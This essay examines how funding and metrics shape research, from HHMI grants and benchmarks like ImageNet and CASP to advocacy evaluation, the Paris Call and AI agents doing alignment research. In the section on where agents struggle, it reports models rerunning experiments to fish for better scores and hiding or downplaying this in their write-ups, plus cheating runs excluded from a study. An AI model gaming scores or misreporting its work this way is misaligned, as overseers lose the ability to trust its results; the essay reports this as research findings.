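Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) use this story in *Incentives and Creativity* to introduce a comparison of two ways to fund biologists. A typical NIH grant pays for a defined project for three to five years and may not be renewed if the scientist has little to show. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds people instead of projects, usually for five years at first, and lets them change direction. At renewal it asks for only five papers. The first review is lenient. Scientists' achievements in the previous term predicted who passed the second review, but not who passed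 the first.

The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes. After dropping people with no good match and weighting the rest to resemble the HHMI group, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that an appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and nearly doubled the number in the most-cited 1%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than their least successful earlier work, as one would expect if they were taking more risks. The two groups' output began to diverge only after four or five years.

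HHMI doesn't choose scientists at random, and its judges may be good at spotting people who were about to do something original. It also gives them a lot of money, and per dollar they published no more than NIH-funded researchers. Prestige seems to explain little, since Azoulay found in separate work that an appointment only slightly and briefly increased citations of papers the scientist had already published. The blog Nintil suspects that the overall effect is too large to be true and doubts that HHMI's model would work beyond a narrow elite.

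A survey of American professors in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) gives more reason for doubt. It asked how hypothetical grants of random size and length would change their research. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Realistic changes in size or length moved the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. On average, professors would give up only about $50,000 to extend a grant by a year. Answers about hypothetical grants may not match behaviour, and HHMI changes much more than the length of a grant. Still, a young safety researcher without a secure job is unlike the tenured professors who said they would take more risks.

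Australia is the usual example of what happens when a government pays for papers. In *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, Butler (2003) reported that the country's share of papers in a major index had risen by 25% in a decade. But its rank for citation impact among 11 wealthy countries had fallen from sixth in 1988 to tenth in 1993. Butler blamed a growing culture of evaluation, in which universities received money based on how much they published, with little regard to quality.

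Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with more years of data and reached the opposite conclusion, that both the quantity and the quality of Australia's research rose after it introduced the new funding. The timing also fits Butler's explanation poorly, because Butler's *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* dates the first payments under a formula that counted publications to the mid-1990s, after the fall in rank. Universities could have responded to earlier pressure, but the Australian case no longer supports a confident claim that counting papers makes research worse. It doesn't show that counting papers improves research either, since quality could have risen for other reasons.

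### Where shared tests worked

One of the best-known successes in AI grew out of a public contest with a single main score. From 2010, the ImageNet challenge asked programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The score was an error rate, the share of images for which the right label wasn't among a program's five best guesses. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a few years nearly everyone in the field had switched to neural networks, and the winning error rate in 2015 was below 4%.

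AlexNet was a diamond in the terms of Hoelzemann and colleagues. Researchers rushed to the same approach, and they were right to. A shared test made its advantage obvious to people who had thought neural networks were a dead end and might otherwise have argued about them for years.

In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested whether years of competing on the same images had produced programs that were good only at ImageNet. They built a new test set in the same way as the original. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, so the old scores had overstated how well the programs handled new images. But the ranking of the programs hardly changed, and those that had improved most on the old test had also improved on the new one. The measure was therefore still useful for comparing programs, despite some distortion from Goodhart's law.

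For protein structure, biologists have run a contest called CASP every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The organisers collect chains whose shapes laboratories are about to publish, and teams predict the shapes before anyone outside those laboratories can know the answer. The main score is

GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

where P1 is the percentage of amino acids placed within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true position, P2 the percentage within two, and so on. A prediction with 60% within one ångström, 80% within two, 95% within four and all of them within eight scores about 84. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 92.4, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods.

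CASP had been using this score for about twenty years by then. For much of the decade up to 2016, the best results on the hardest proteins barely improved. DeepMind could use the score to tell when it had succeeded, but it also needed better neural networks, far more computing power and a public archive of well over 100,000 known structures to train on. Someone who concluded from the stalled scores in 2014 that protein folding was intractable would have been proved wrong by 2020.

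ImageNet and CASP are also famous because they worked. Many benchmarks have led to no real progress, and nobody has counted them, so a funder can't infer from these two successes how often a shared test leads to rapid progress.

Other sciences show what a helpful test looks like. In CASP, a contest to predict protein structures, the score measures something very close to what biologists wanted to know, which was the protein's shape. A laboratory can establish the right answer without relying on anyone's theory of folding, and the contest doesn't change how the protein folds. Teams can't train on the answers, because nobody has published them, and a bad prediction harms no one.

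### What carries over to AI safety

Some safety problems come fairly close to this. A jailbreak attempt either gets a model to produce the forbidden answer or it doesn't, and testers can keep inventing attacks that developers haven't seen. Researchers who train a model to have a secret goal know what the goal is, so they can check whether a method finds it. But nobody has an independent measurement of whether an ordinary model is deceiving its testers, and a model, unlike a protein, may recognise that it is being tested. The right answer about the sharp left turn that Soares expects would arrive too late to score anyone's prediction.

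The streetlight model applies differently to AI safety. A safety method that works benefits everyone whose life it protects, whoever paid for it, so researchers have the same reason as the model's players to leave exploration to others. But the players learn what each project is really worth, while safety researchers mostly learn a score. As with sparse autoencoders, the score can rise without showing that a project is worth much, and a worthless project with a rising score could keep a field from exploring alternatives, just as a ruby does. Wentworth would say that much of the field is in that position, but the model can't be used to determine whether a given project is a ruby, a topaz or a diamond.

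Competition is a risky remedy in this field. Rewarding whoever makes a discovery first may spread people across more projects, but Hoelzemann and colleagues cite evidence that racing also lowers the quality of research. Coordination looks more promising because AI safety has something close to a coordinator in Coefficient Giving, which provides about half of the philanthropic money that Manifund counted for 2026. A funder that size gains from a discovery wherever it happens, and in the worked example it would want four of the five people on untried projects. It would have to keep paying those who found nothing, as HHMI does at its first review.

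Time matters as much as money. In the worked example, a third round would make exploring worthwhile even for a person acting alone, since a loss of 2.4 would be followed by two chances to gain 1.8. With only one round, exploring would be pointless. A researcher on a six-month grant is close to that one-round case, whereas HHMI's scientists needed four or five years to pull ahead. A researcher who believes dangerous AI is only two or three years away is also close to it, and has a good reason to work on whatever already helps a little.

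Publishing failures is easier than any of this. In both the model and the experiment, news that a project was worthless did not discourage exploration. Google DeepMind's report on its disappointing autoencoders was useful because other teams could stop trying the same thing. A funder could require such reports from everyone it pays.

All of this evidence concerns scientists choosing among scientific projects, such as geneticists studying some genes rather than others. None of these studies showed people leaving policy work for laboratory research. The experiments therefore support Wentworth's worry about theory and easier research much more directly than they support the claim that metrics draw people away from institutions.

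## How institutional and epistemic work can be judged

Anyone who wants funders to support more institutional or epistemic work has to explain how to tell good projects from bad ones. Foundations that pay for political advocacy have had this problem for decades, and some rely on experienced people's judgement instead of scores. Judgement can fail too, and a funder may find its failures harder to notice than those of a bad metric.

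### Why policy effects resist scoring

*The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011), by Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, compares two American campaigns. Supporters of health care reform worked for decades, failed badly in the early 1990s, and got their law in 2010. Supporters of a cap on carbon emissions also worked for more than a decade, with a broad coalition, large businesses and a former vice president with an Oscar-winning film on their side, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck. A funder who counted reports, allies and media coverage a few years earlier would have had little reason to expect one campaign to succeed and the other to fail.

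Progress can also stop for decades and then resume suddenly. A tactic's past record is a poor guide to its future success because opponents learn. Flooding Congress with phone calls, for example, worked until everyone did it. In an interview for Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, since advocates need to be ready but chance mostly decides when they succeed.

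AI policy is also hard to judge because the worst outcomes are rare. Suppose a new law either halves the yearly chance of an AI disaster, from 2% to 1%, or does nothing, and an evaluator thinks the two equally likely. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 90% if the law works and 82% if it doesn't. After ten such years, the evaluator's confidence that the law works should rise from 50% to only about 53%. Reaching 90% would take more than 200 years without a disaster.

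A health charity can compare villages that received bed nets with villages that didn't. Someone evaluating a national law on advanced AI has no such clean comparison, because the law covers every company in the country at once, and companies abroad may copy the rule or change their behaviour for other reasons.

### Judging the advocates

Because single campaigns are so hard to assess, Teles and Schmitt suggest that funders judge organisations instead. Their advice amounts to the following procedure:

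1. Bet on a wide range of organisations, tactics and issues, and don't punish staff for failures.
2. Hire grant officers who know the politics of the issue, and keep them long enough for advocates to trust them.
3. Read the work that organisations already produce, instead of asking them for long reports and doubtful metrics.
4. Find out whom other people in the field listen to and whom policymakers take seriously.
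5. Judge whether an organisation can change tactics when circumstances change, and whether it makes other groups more effective.
6. Assess all the grants together, over the longest practical period.

Some signs of success would look like failure on a simple metric. An organisation that trains young advocates and keeps losing them to better-known groups has high staff turnover, but it may be doing a lot for its cause. A law also has to last after it passes. Airline deregulation in the United States survived strong early opposition, while the tax reform of 1986 was gradually undone.

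A group of grants gives better evidence of a grantmaker's skill than a single grant does. In an invented example, a good grantmaker's advocacy grants succeed 10% of the time and a poor one's 2%, and a board thinks its new grantmaker is equally likely to be either. After one failed grant, the chance that the grantmaker is good falls only from 50% to 48%. After 20 failures in 20 grants, it falls to about 15%. But this calculation assumes that the grants are independent. If all 20 depended on the same election, the board would learn little more from them than from one.

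The method relies heavily on what people in the field think of each other. Teles and Schmitt admit that rivals for the same money may be too harsh, friends may be too generous, and all advocates have reason to exaggerate their own importance. A grant officer close to the politics will also make friends there. If the officer's judgement rests on years of private conversations, the board can't easily distinguish expertise from favouritism.

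Professional evaluators, replying in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, agreed that advocates can rarely predict how change will happen. They ask their clients to spell out their assumptions and then check which ones were wrong. In a separate article for the Review, other evaluators rejected the view that advocacy evaluation is more an art than a science. The Review's *Assessing Advocacy* offers a framework of nine conditions, including effective champions and good timing, to supplement a funder's judgement.

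The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Teles told Firetail that he is not "a complete measurement nihilist". He wants to know what an organisation measures to improve its work, but worries that advocates will start performing for donors who look at the numbers. He dislikes counts of downloads, page views and retweets. AI advocates use similar figures. The campaign for international red lines on AI, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, advertises more than 300 prominent supporters, more than 90 organisations and 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes. These numbers may help it recruit more supporters, but they don't show whether any government is closer to adopting a red line.

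A funder could combine the approaches by having its grant officer rate the conditions for success and write down a few predictions before making a grant. The officer would still use judgement, but colleagues could check it later. This takes time, which AI safety's overstretched grantmakers don't have. But policy work is in one respect easier to judge than alignment theory. People have watched many laws pass and fail, so an experienced lobbyist can often recognise a hopeless plan, whereas nobody has yet seen a theory that solves alignment for very capable systems.

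### Paying for projects that will probably fail

Holden Karnofsky made a related case in *Hits-Based Giving* (2016), an essay for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He treats a $1 million grant that will certainly prevent 500 deaths as no better than one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, because both prevent 500 on average. He suspects that much of the best philanthropy works like the second grant, with a few huge successes making up for many failures.

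Karnofsky's examples are the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the farming research behind the Green Revolution, Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill, and conservative donors' long investment in changing American law, which he takes from a book by Teles. He acknowledges that looking only at successes may mislead, but replies that few philanthropists were prominent in these areas, so he hasn't chosen three successes from thousands of candidates.

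A funder following Karnofsky first considers how important, neglected and tractable a problem is, then imagines a project's best and worst plausible results. The worst case matters because a grant can do harm as well as fail. A staff member studies the subject in depth, or finds someone trustworthy who has, and looks into why other funders haven't supported the idea. Very few people make the final decision, since a large committee would tend to choose something merely defensible. The funder then backs a strong leader with as few conditions as possible.

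Open Philanthropy also doesn't require strong evidence, expert agreement or a convincing public explanation. Karnofsky feared that staff would avoid good grants if they had to think about how to justify them in writing, so the organization separated the decision from the public write-up, which other staff produced later. This helps projects that are hard to explain get funded, but it also shields bad decisions from outside criticism.

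Karnofsky was open about the risk of favouring friends. He lived with people who shared his interest in effective altruism, and thought that excluding friends as advisers or applicants would deprive him of some of the opinions he valued most. His safeguards were to tell decision-makers about relationships, look for the best counterarguments, and consult staff who had no ties to the applicant. Since August 2017, however, the organisation has not written publicly about personal relationships with the groups it funds, so outsiders can't check whether the safeguards work.

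Hits-based giving can also become impossible to prove wrong, because a funder that expects nine grants in ten to fail can treat each failure as expected. In *How many hits does hits based giving get*, Peter Wildeford (2016) proposed a study to count the successes. For such a study, the funder would need to define a hit before making the grants, and the study would need to measure the size of each hit. If one grant in ten succeeds, each success must do ten times as much good as a reliable grant of the same cost to break even, or twenty times as much if only one in twenty succeeds.

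In AI safety, a funder's biggest success would be a prevented catastrophe, which nobody could count. The funder would have to settle for earlier signs, such as a company changing its release rules because of a grantee's work. Kwa's proposal to pay researchers more for results that are hard to evaluate has the same difficulty, because someone still has to decide which results deserve the money.

Coefficient Giving now describes its approach more moderately. It expects some grants to have no impact, many to perform about as well as it predicted, and a few to account for a disproportionate share of the good it does. If staff record what they expect from each grant, this version is easier to test, because many results should be close to the predictions.

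### The earlier dispute over measurable charity

Effective altruists had a similar argument about global poverty. In a 2015 article for Boston Review, the political scientist Emily Clough argued that relying on randomised trials made them overlook politics. A trial can show that a charity's school helps the children who attend it, but may miss what happens to the state school nearby if the parents most likely to demand improvements move their children to the charity's school. *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, added that the movement's measures leave out collective goods such as a community's power to act for itself.

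Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours replied that effective altruists had nothing against systemic change and that many already worked on it. This answers the charge that their principles exclude political work. But a movement can approve of political work and still give most of its money to projects that are easy to test.

In *Growth and the case against randomista development* (2020), John Halstead and Hauke Hillebrandt argued that research and advocacy to raise economic growth in poorer countries probably do more good than the programmes that randomised trials support. Their case relies on estimates, so criticising measurable charity doesn't require giving up numbers. But a guess about a small probability can decide the result. For example, a 1% chance of adding $10 billion to a country's income is worth $100 million on average, but if the chance is really 0.01%, it is worth $1 million.

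Funders responded partly by dividing the work. GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, continued to recommend charities with strong evidence. By April 2016, Open Philanthropy was working on criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and macroeconomic policy, using what Karnofsky called very different principles. The critics may deserve little credit, since the change was under way before Clough's article. The division shows that a movement attached to measurement can set aside money for work it can't measure well, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. It doesn't prove that the political grants did more good.

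### Evaluating the Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a current case an evaluator can practise on. Governments and AI companies signed it on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron.

Even the number of signatories differs between official copies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil-society groups, and leaves the list open for more. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, omitting Sakana AI. Every signature also counts equally in the total. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. Google's signature would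 have raised the company count by one, as would that of a firm that trains no frontier models.

The declaration has three main commitments, which contain roughly a dozen narrower pledges. For some of them, an evaluator could distinguish outputs from effects like this:

| Pledge | What is easy to count | What would show a real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Publish evaluation findings in a standard format | Reports in the shared repository | A developer changes a model because of another signatory's finding |
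| Support independent evaluation | Evaluators with access | Evaluators find a serious fault and the developer fixes it before release |
| Be able to shut models down, including during training and internal use | Companies that report having a mechanism | The mechanism stops a model in an unannounced drill |
| Share warnings about serious incidents | Warnings sent | Other companies prevent the same failure |
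| Give whistleblowers safe channels | Channels opened | Employees use them, suffer no retaliation and get dangerous practices changed |

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 yes-or-no indicators to score 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

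A zero meant that the researchers found no adequate public evidence from the company, so a company with good security could score zero if it published nothing about it. Some indicators were very easy to meet, such as whether a company "advances AI safety research". The study measured disclosure more than risk, and it couldn't show whether companies had changed their behaviour because of their commitments. It recommends that companies report publicly on their actions six months after making a commitment, which would be May 2027 for the Paris signatories.

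The Paris text would be hard to score even with such reports. Developers promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so a company that refuses access can say that access wasn't appropriate. The text has no deadlines and, as Stanciuc's article notes, no shared risk limits. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak.

To estimate the declaration's effect, an evaluator could compare signatories with companies that didn't sign, before and after November 2026. For example, signatories might go from giving outside evaluators access to 60% of their new models to 80%, while the others go from 50% to 65%. The estimated effect would be 5 points, the difference between the signatories' 20-point increase and the others' 15-point increase. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved equally, which is doubtful because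 companies that sign may have been planning to improve anyway. Google might also copy the signatories, which would make the estimate too low. With so few companies, one unusual decision could change the result.

The British government wants to bring international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). If the G20 adopted the Paris declaration's wording, the declaration would have influenced another agreement. That would be a larger effect than gaining a signature, but a smaller one than changing what companies do.

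Dividing credit is harder still, because the declaration builds on the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, a G7 meeting and a Security Council meeting. An evaluator could look for signs of particular people's work in the drafts. For instance, the Élysée and Dutch copies of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas that need urgent results, but Canada's copy omits the word from that passage. If someone had campaigned for verification, officials might be able to say whether this persuaded them. The evaluator should ask each participant separately about their own and other people's contributions.

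The usual way to assign credit is to ask what would have happened without each participant, but this can give strange results. If the declaration was worth 100 units and needed only France as host and a draft from either of two groups, France gets credit for all 100 units, because they would be lost without it. Each group gets zero, because the other would have written the draft, even though the declaration needed one. If the declaration had needed both groups, France and each group would get 100, making 300 in total.

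The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides credit so that the shares add up to 100 units. The evaluator lists every order in which the three could have joined, gives all 100 units in each order to whoever completes the set needed for a declaration, and averages the results. If either group's draft is enough, France completes the set in four of the six orders and each group does so in one, so France gets about 67 units and each group about 17. This divides praise fairly, but a funder considering a grant to one group still needs to know what the money would change. If the other group would do the same work anyway, the grant may change nothing. And if governments would have agreed on a similar text a year later, everyone in Paris together deserves credit for only one year of the declaration's effects.

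### Scoring forecasts and persuasion

Some epistemic work is much easier to score. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests in which AI systems and professional forecasters answer the same questions, and the AI systems don't see the professionals' answers. Both typically predict outcomes that become known within months, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter or whether OpenAI will file for a stock-market listing by a certain date.

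On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the professional team gave. If the bots gave 80% to an event that occurred and the professionals gave 90%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.8/0.9), or about −12. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the average was −0.26 by summer 2026. Chance could easily account for a gap that small, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

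A team of the ten best bots did far better than a team of all 274, which scored about −12. A ministry that wanted AI forecasts would therefore probably do better to combine a few good systems than to average every one it could find.

But forecasting scores can have poor construct validity too. A perfect record means little if the questions were easy, which is why Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* recommends comparing forecasters with one another. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI models with people who have exceptional forecasting records. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) objects to what the benchmark's market questions measure. The forecasters received the current market price, so a program could do well by copying it. 442 forecasters did worse than that price, and none beat it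 once Dominus allowed for the number of forecasters tested.

An accurate forecast is also worth nothing to an institution that would have made the same decision without it. If an official can pay $10 million for a safeguard that would prevent a $100 million loss, paying makes sense when the chance of the loss is above 10%. Raising the forecast from 30% to 60% doesn't change the decision, though it improves the Brier score from 0.49 to 0.16 if the loss would have occurred without the safeguard. Lowering it from 12% to 5% saves the official $10 million if no loss was coming, but improves the Brier score by only about 0.01.

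Many of the forecasts that officials need can't be scored, because officials want to know what would happen under each of several policies but will see the result of only the one they choose. For decisions that come up often, such as which companies to inspect, a government could give forecasts to a random half of its offices and compare what the two groups find. For a rare decision, officials could at least record what they intended to do before they saw the forecast. If they never change their plans after seeing forecasts, the forecasting project hasn't helped them decide, even if its forecasts score well.

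Persuasion can also be measured. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) tested a chatbot that covertly argued against people's views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion among the 3,160 participants had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

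Donations are better evidence than survey answers because donors give something up. Neither measure shows whether people's beliefs became more accurate. An advocacy group that judged itself by how many minds it changed would give the same score to a sound argument and an equally persuasive falsehood, and AI makes both easier to produce.

Some researchers want to use AI to help groups reason together. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system that reads people's opinions on a political question and drafts a statement the group might accept. Participants criticise the draft, and the system revises it. Across experiments with more than 5,000 people in total, all in Britain, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and often moved toward a shared view.

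The researchers judged the system by people's ratings and by how far opinions converged. These are reasonable measures for a mediator, but a group can converge on a mistake. To test whether such a system improves reasoning, researchers could give groups questions whose answers will become known later, and give the correct evidence to only one or two members. A good system would help the others notice that evidence, even if this slowed agreement.

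## How AI-run research changes the incentive

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do some of the research that funders and employers are trying to steer. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that over the past year many evaluations have found agents making progress on tasks where success is easy to verify. If agents make safety work that can be scored cheap and leave other work as expensive as before, the incentive to do measurable work might grow. It might also weaken, because few people will want to build a career on work that agents do for a few dollars an hour.

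### Why a score helps an agent

An automatic score helps during training, when developers can reward a model for good attempts without asking a person to judge each one. It also helps while the agent works. An agent that tries 150 ideas, each with a 2% chance of succeeding, has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. Scoring all 150 takes only computing time if a computer does it, but about a month of full-time work if a person needs an hour to judge each idea.

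The same search also selects for luck. If none of the 150 ideas has any effect, but each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest-scoring idea will still appear to have gained about 8 points.

Anthropic has published two experiments in which AI agents did alignment research measured by a set score. One, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, studies how to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with proper training. Two researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and reached 0.23. Agents running Claude reached 0.97 after five more days, for about $18,000.

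Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents to work on ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round an agent proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and received a score on three to five benchmarks:

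share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model whose score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over.

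For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents had an advantage, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues take the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers were paid $150.

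Import AI (2026), commenting on the earlier experiment, called proposing research directions the only meaningful role left to people. But Chen and colleagues found that agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea. People may therefore have little advantage in choosing how to attack a problem once someone has turned it into a good set of benchmarks, though they may have an advantage in deciding what those benchmarks should be.

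### Where agents still struggle

A measurable score isn't always enough for AI to match human researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. Human researchers had recently published one that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but only 15% after allowing for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

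Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got better numbers by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model) but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own reruns out entirely. In their write-ups, both models also explained mechanisms that did little at length and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check everything carefully, which removes much of the saving from using AI.

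Chen and colleagues had fewer problems of this kind. They monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. Their agents could also search the literature, while Epoch AI's had no internet access and had to find something new. Agents may do best when they have a score to improve and can improve it by combining known methods well.

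Figures from inside a company don't fit a simple rule either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how the company's own agents perform. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the increase isn't a clean measure of ability. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, even though a computer can easily measure whether such code is fast and gives the right output.

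In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that has no automatic score. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The papers' original authors graded the agents' work on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one agent a 2 and the other a 1.

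The agents could do nearly all the engineering, which most collaborators surveyed beforehand hadn't expected. The agents' judgement was much worse. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and kept the same flawed design. The reviewers raised many of the faults that human experts later found, so a developer might be able to train agents on such reviews. But both of the agents' papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

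Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Companies have since released stronger models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve, so a list of what agents can't do may go out of date before anyone has a good test for those abilities.

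### Carlsmith's distinction

In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith distinguishes empirical alignment research, which is relatively easy to evaluate, from conceptual alignment research, which is harder. Researchers can test whether a training method reduces deception by running an experiment that others can repeat. But the claim that a certain kind of training will eventually produce an AI that schemes, or secretly works against its developers, rests mainly on argument, and experts may disagree about it for years. Carlsmith hopes that automating the empirical work safely will help people automate the conceptual work too, for instance by improving their methods for checking AI output.

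Kirgis and colleagues' results complicate this, because both of their projects were empirical and the agents still failed. Even when an experiment is easy to repeat, it can be hard to judge whether it was the right one to run. Problems that are hard to evaluate can also become measurable. Supervising a system more capable than oneself is a standard example of such a problem, but Anthropic made a version of it scorable by using a weak model in place of the human supervisor.

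*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a programme in which each generation of agents helps people align the next. The programme's final product is a calibrated probability that the next agent isn't scheming. Thousands of benchmark results could inform that estimate, but somebody would have to decide how much weight to give each one, and no benchmark measures how well they do that. If agents produce results far faster than people can weigh them, that step will limit the programme.

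### Attempts to score judgement

Some researchers are trying to measure the judgement that agents lack. *TastyBench* divides research taste into strategic taste, which includes choosing important problems, and tactical taste, which includes designing experiments that distinguish between hypotheses.

Tactical taste looks easier to score. A model and several human experts could each design experiments for the same problems, with one coding agent running them all so that programming skill made no difference. The winner would be whoever reached a correct answer with the least computing power.

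If models began to win such a contest, human researchers could no longer assume that they design experiments better than models do. But the contest couldn't measure whether a model picks problems worth solving, because somebody would have chosen the problems in advance. A model that won could still spend a year running efficient experiments on an unimportant question.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, come a little closer to measuring strategic taste. They show models two proposals for empirical safety research and ask which one experienced researchers preferred. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for agreement among people. To get agreement that high, Baig and colleagues had the researchers discuss their differences and kept only strongly held judgements. This makes the test cleaner, but it tends to remove the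 disputed cases, where a funder most needs help. One commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

Agreement with researchers also doesn't show whether the research they prefer reduces risk. A model trained to do well on *TASTE* would learn to favor what experienced researchers favor, which, if Wentworth is right about the field, is research on problems chosen because they are easy to work on.

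### When papers become cheap

AI is also making papers easier to produce. On 1 October 2026, the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Most people probably never posted more than two papers a month, so the limit affects only the most prolific submitters and doesn't address growth in the number of submitters.

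The theory conference STOC now limits each author to five submissions for a similar reason. Its committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Reviewers can't easily filter out the extra papers. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Someone who can generate papers with little effort can therefore submit many and mention only the acceptances. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of getting in, submitting ten gives a 65% chance of at least one acceptance. A limit of five would reduce that to 41%.

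These limits ration reviewers' attention, but they don't help a hiring committee decide whom to hire. Fortnow discusses a proposal that goes further, under which committees would consider at most three recent works. A fourth recent paper would then be worth nothing to an applicant, who would do better to spend the time on the other three. The limit doesn't cover older work, so candidates with many papers from before July 2026 would keep their advantage for some years.

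The proposal wouldn't necessarily help unscored work, even if every department adopted it. A committee could still choose three papers with impressive benchmark results. And someone who spent those years helping a regulator draft rules might have no papers to submit.

### Two predictions

One prediction is that scored work will multiply while unscored work falls further behind. Agents will produce more results for each dollar, funders will see them, and the selection that Wentworth describes will speed up. The other prediction is that scored work will become so cheap that people leave it to agents and move to what agents can't do. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of Anthropic's earlier experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say that alignment has far more exciting directions than researchers to pursue them. If so, people whose benchmark work is automated will have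 plenty of other research to do.

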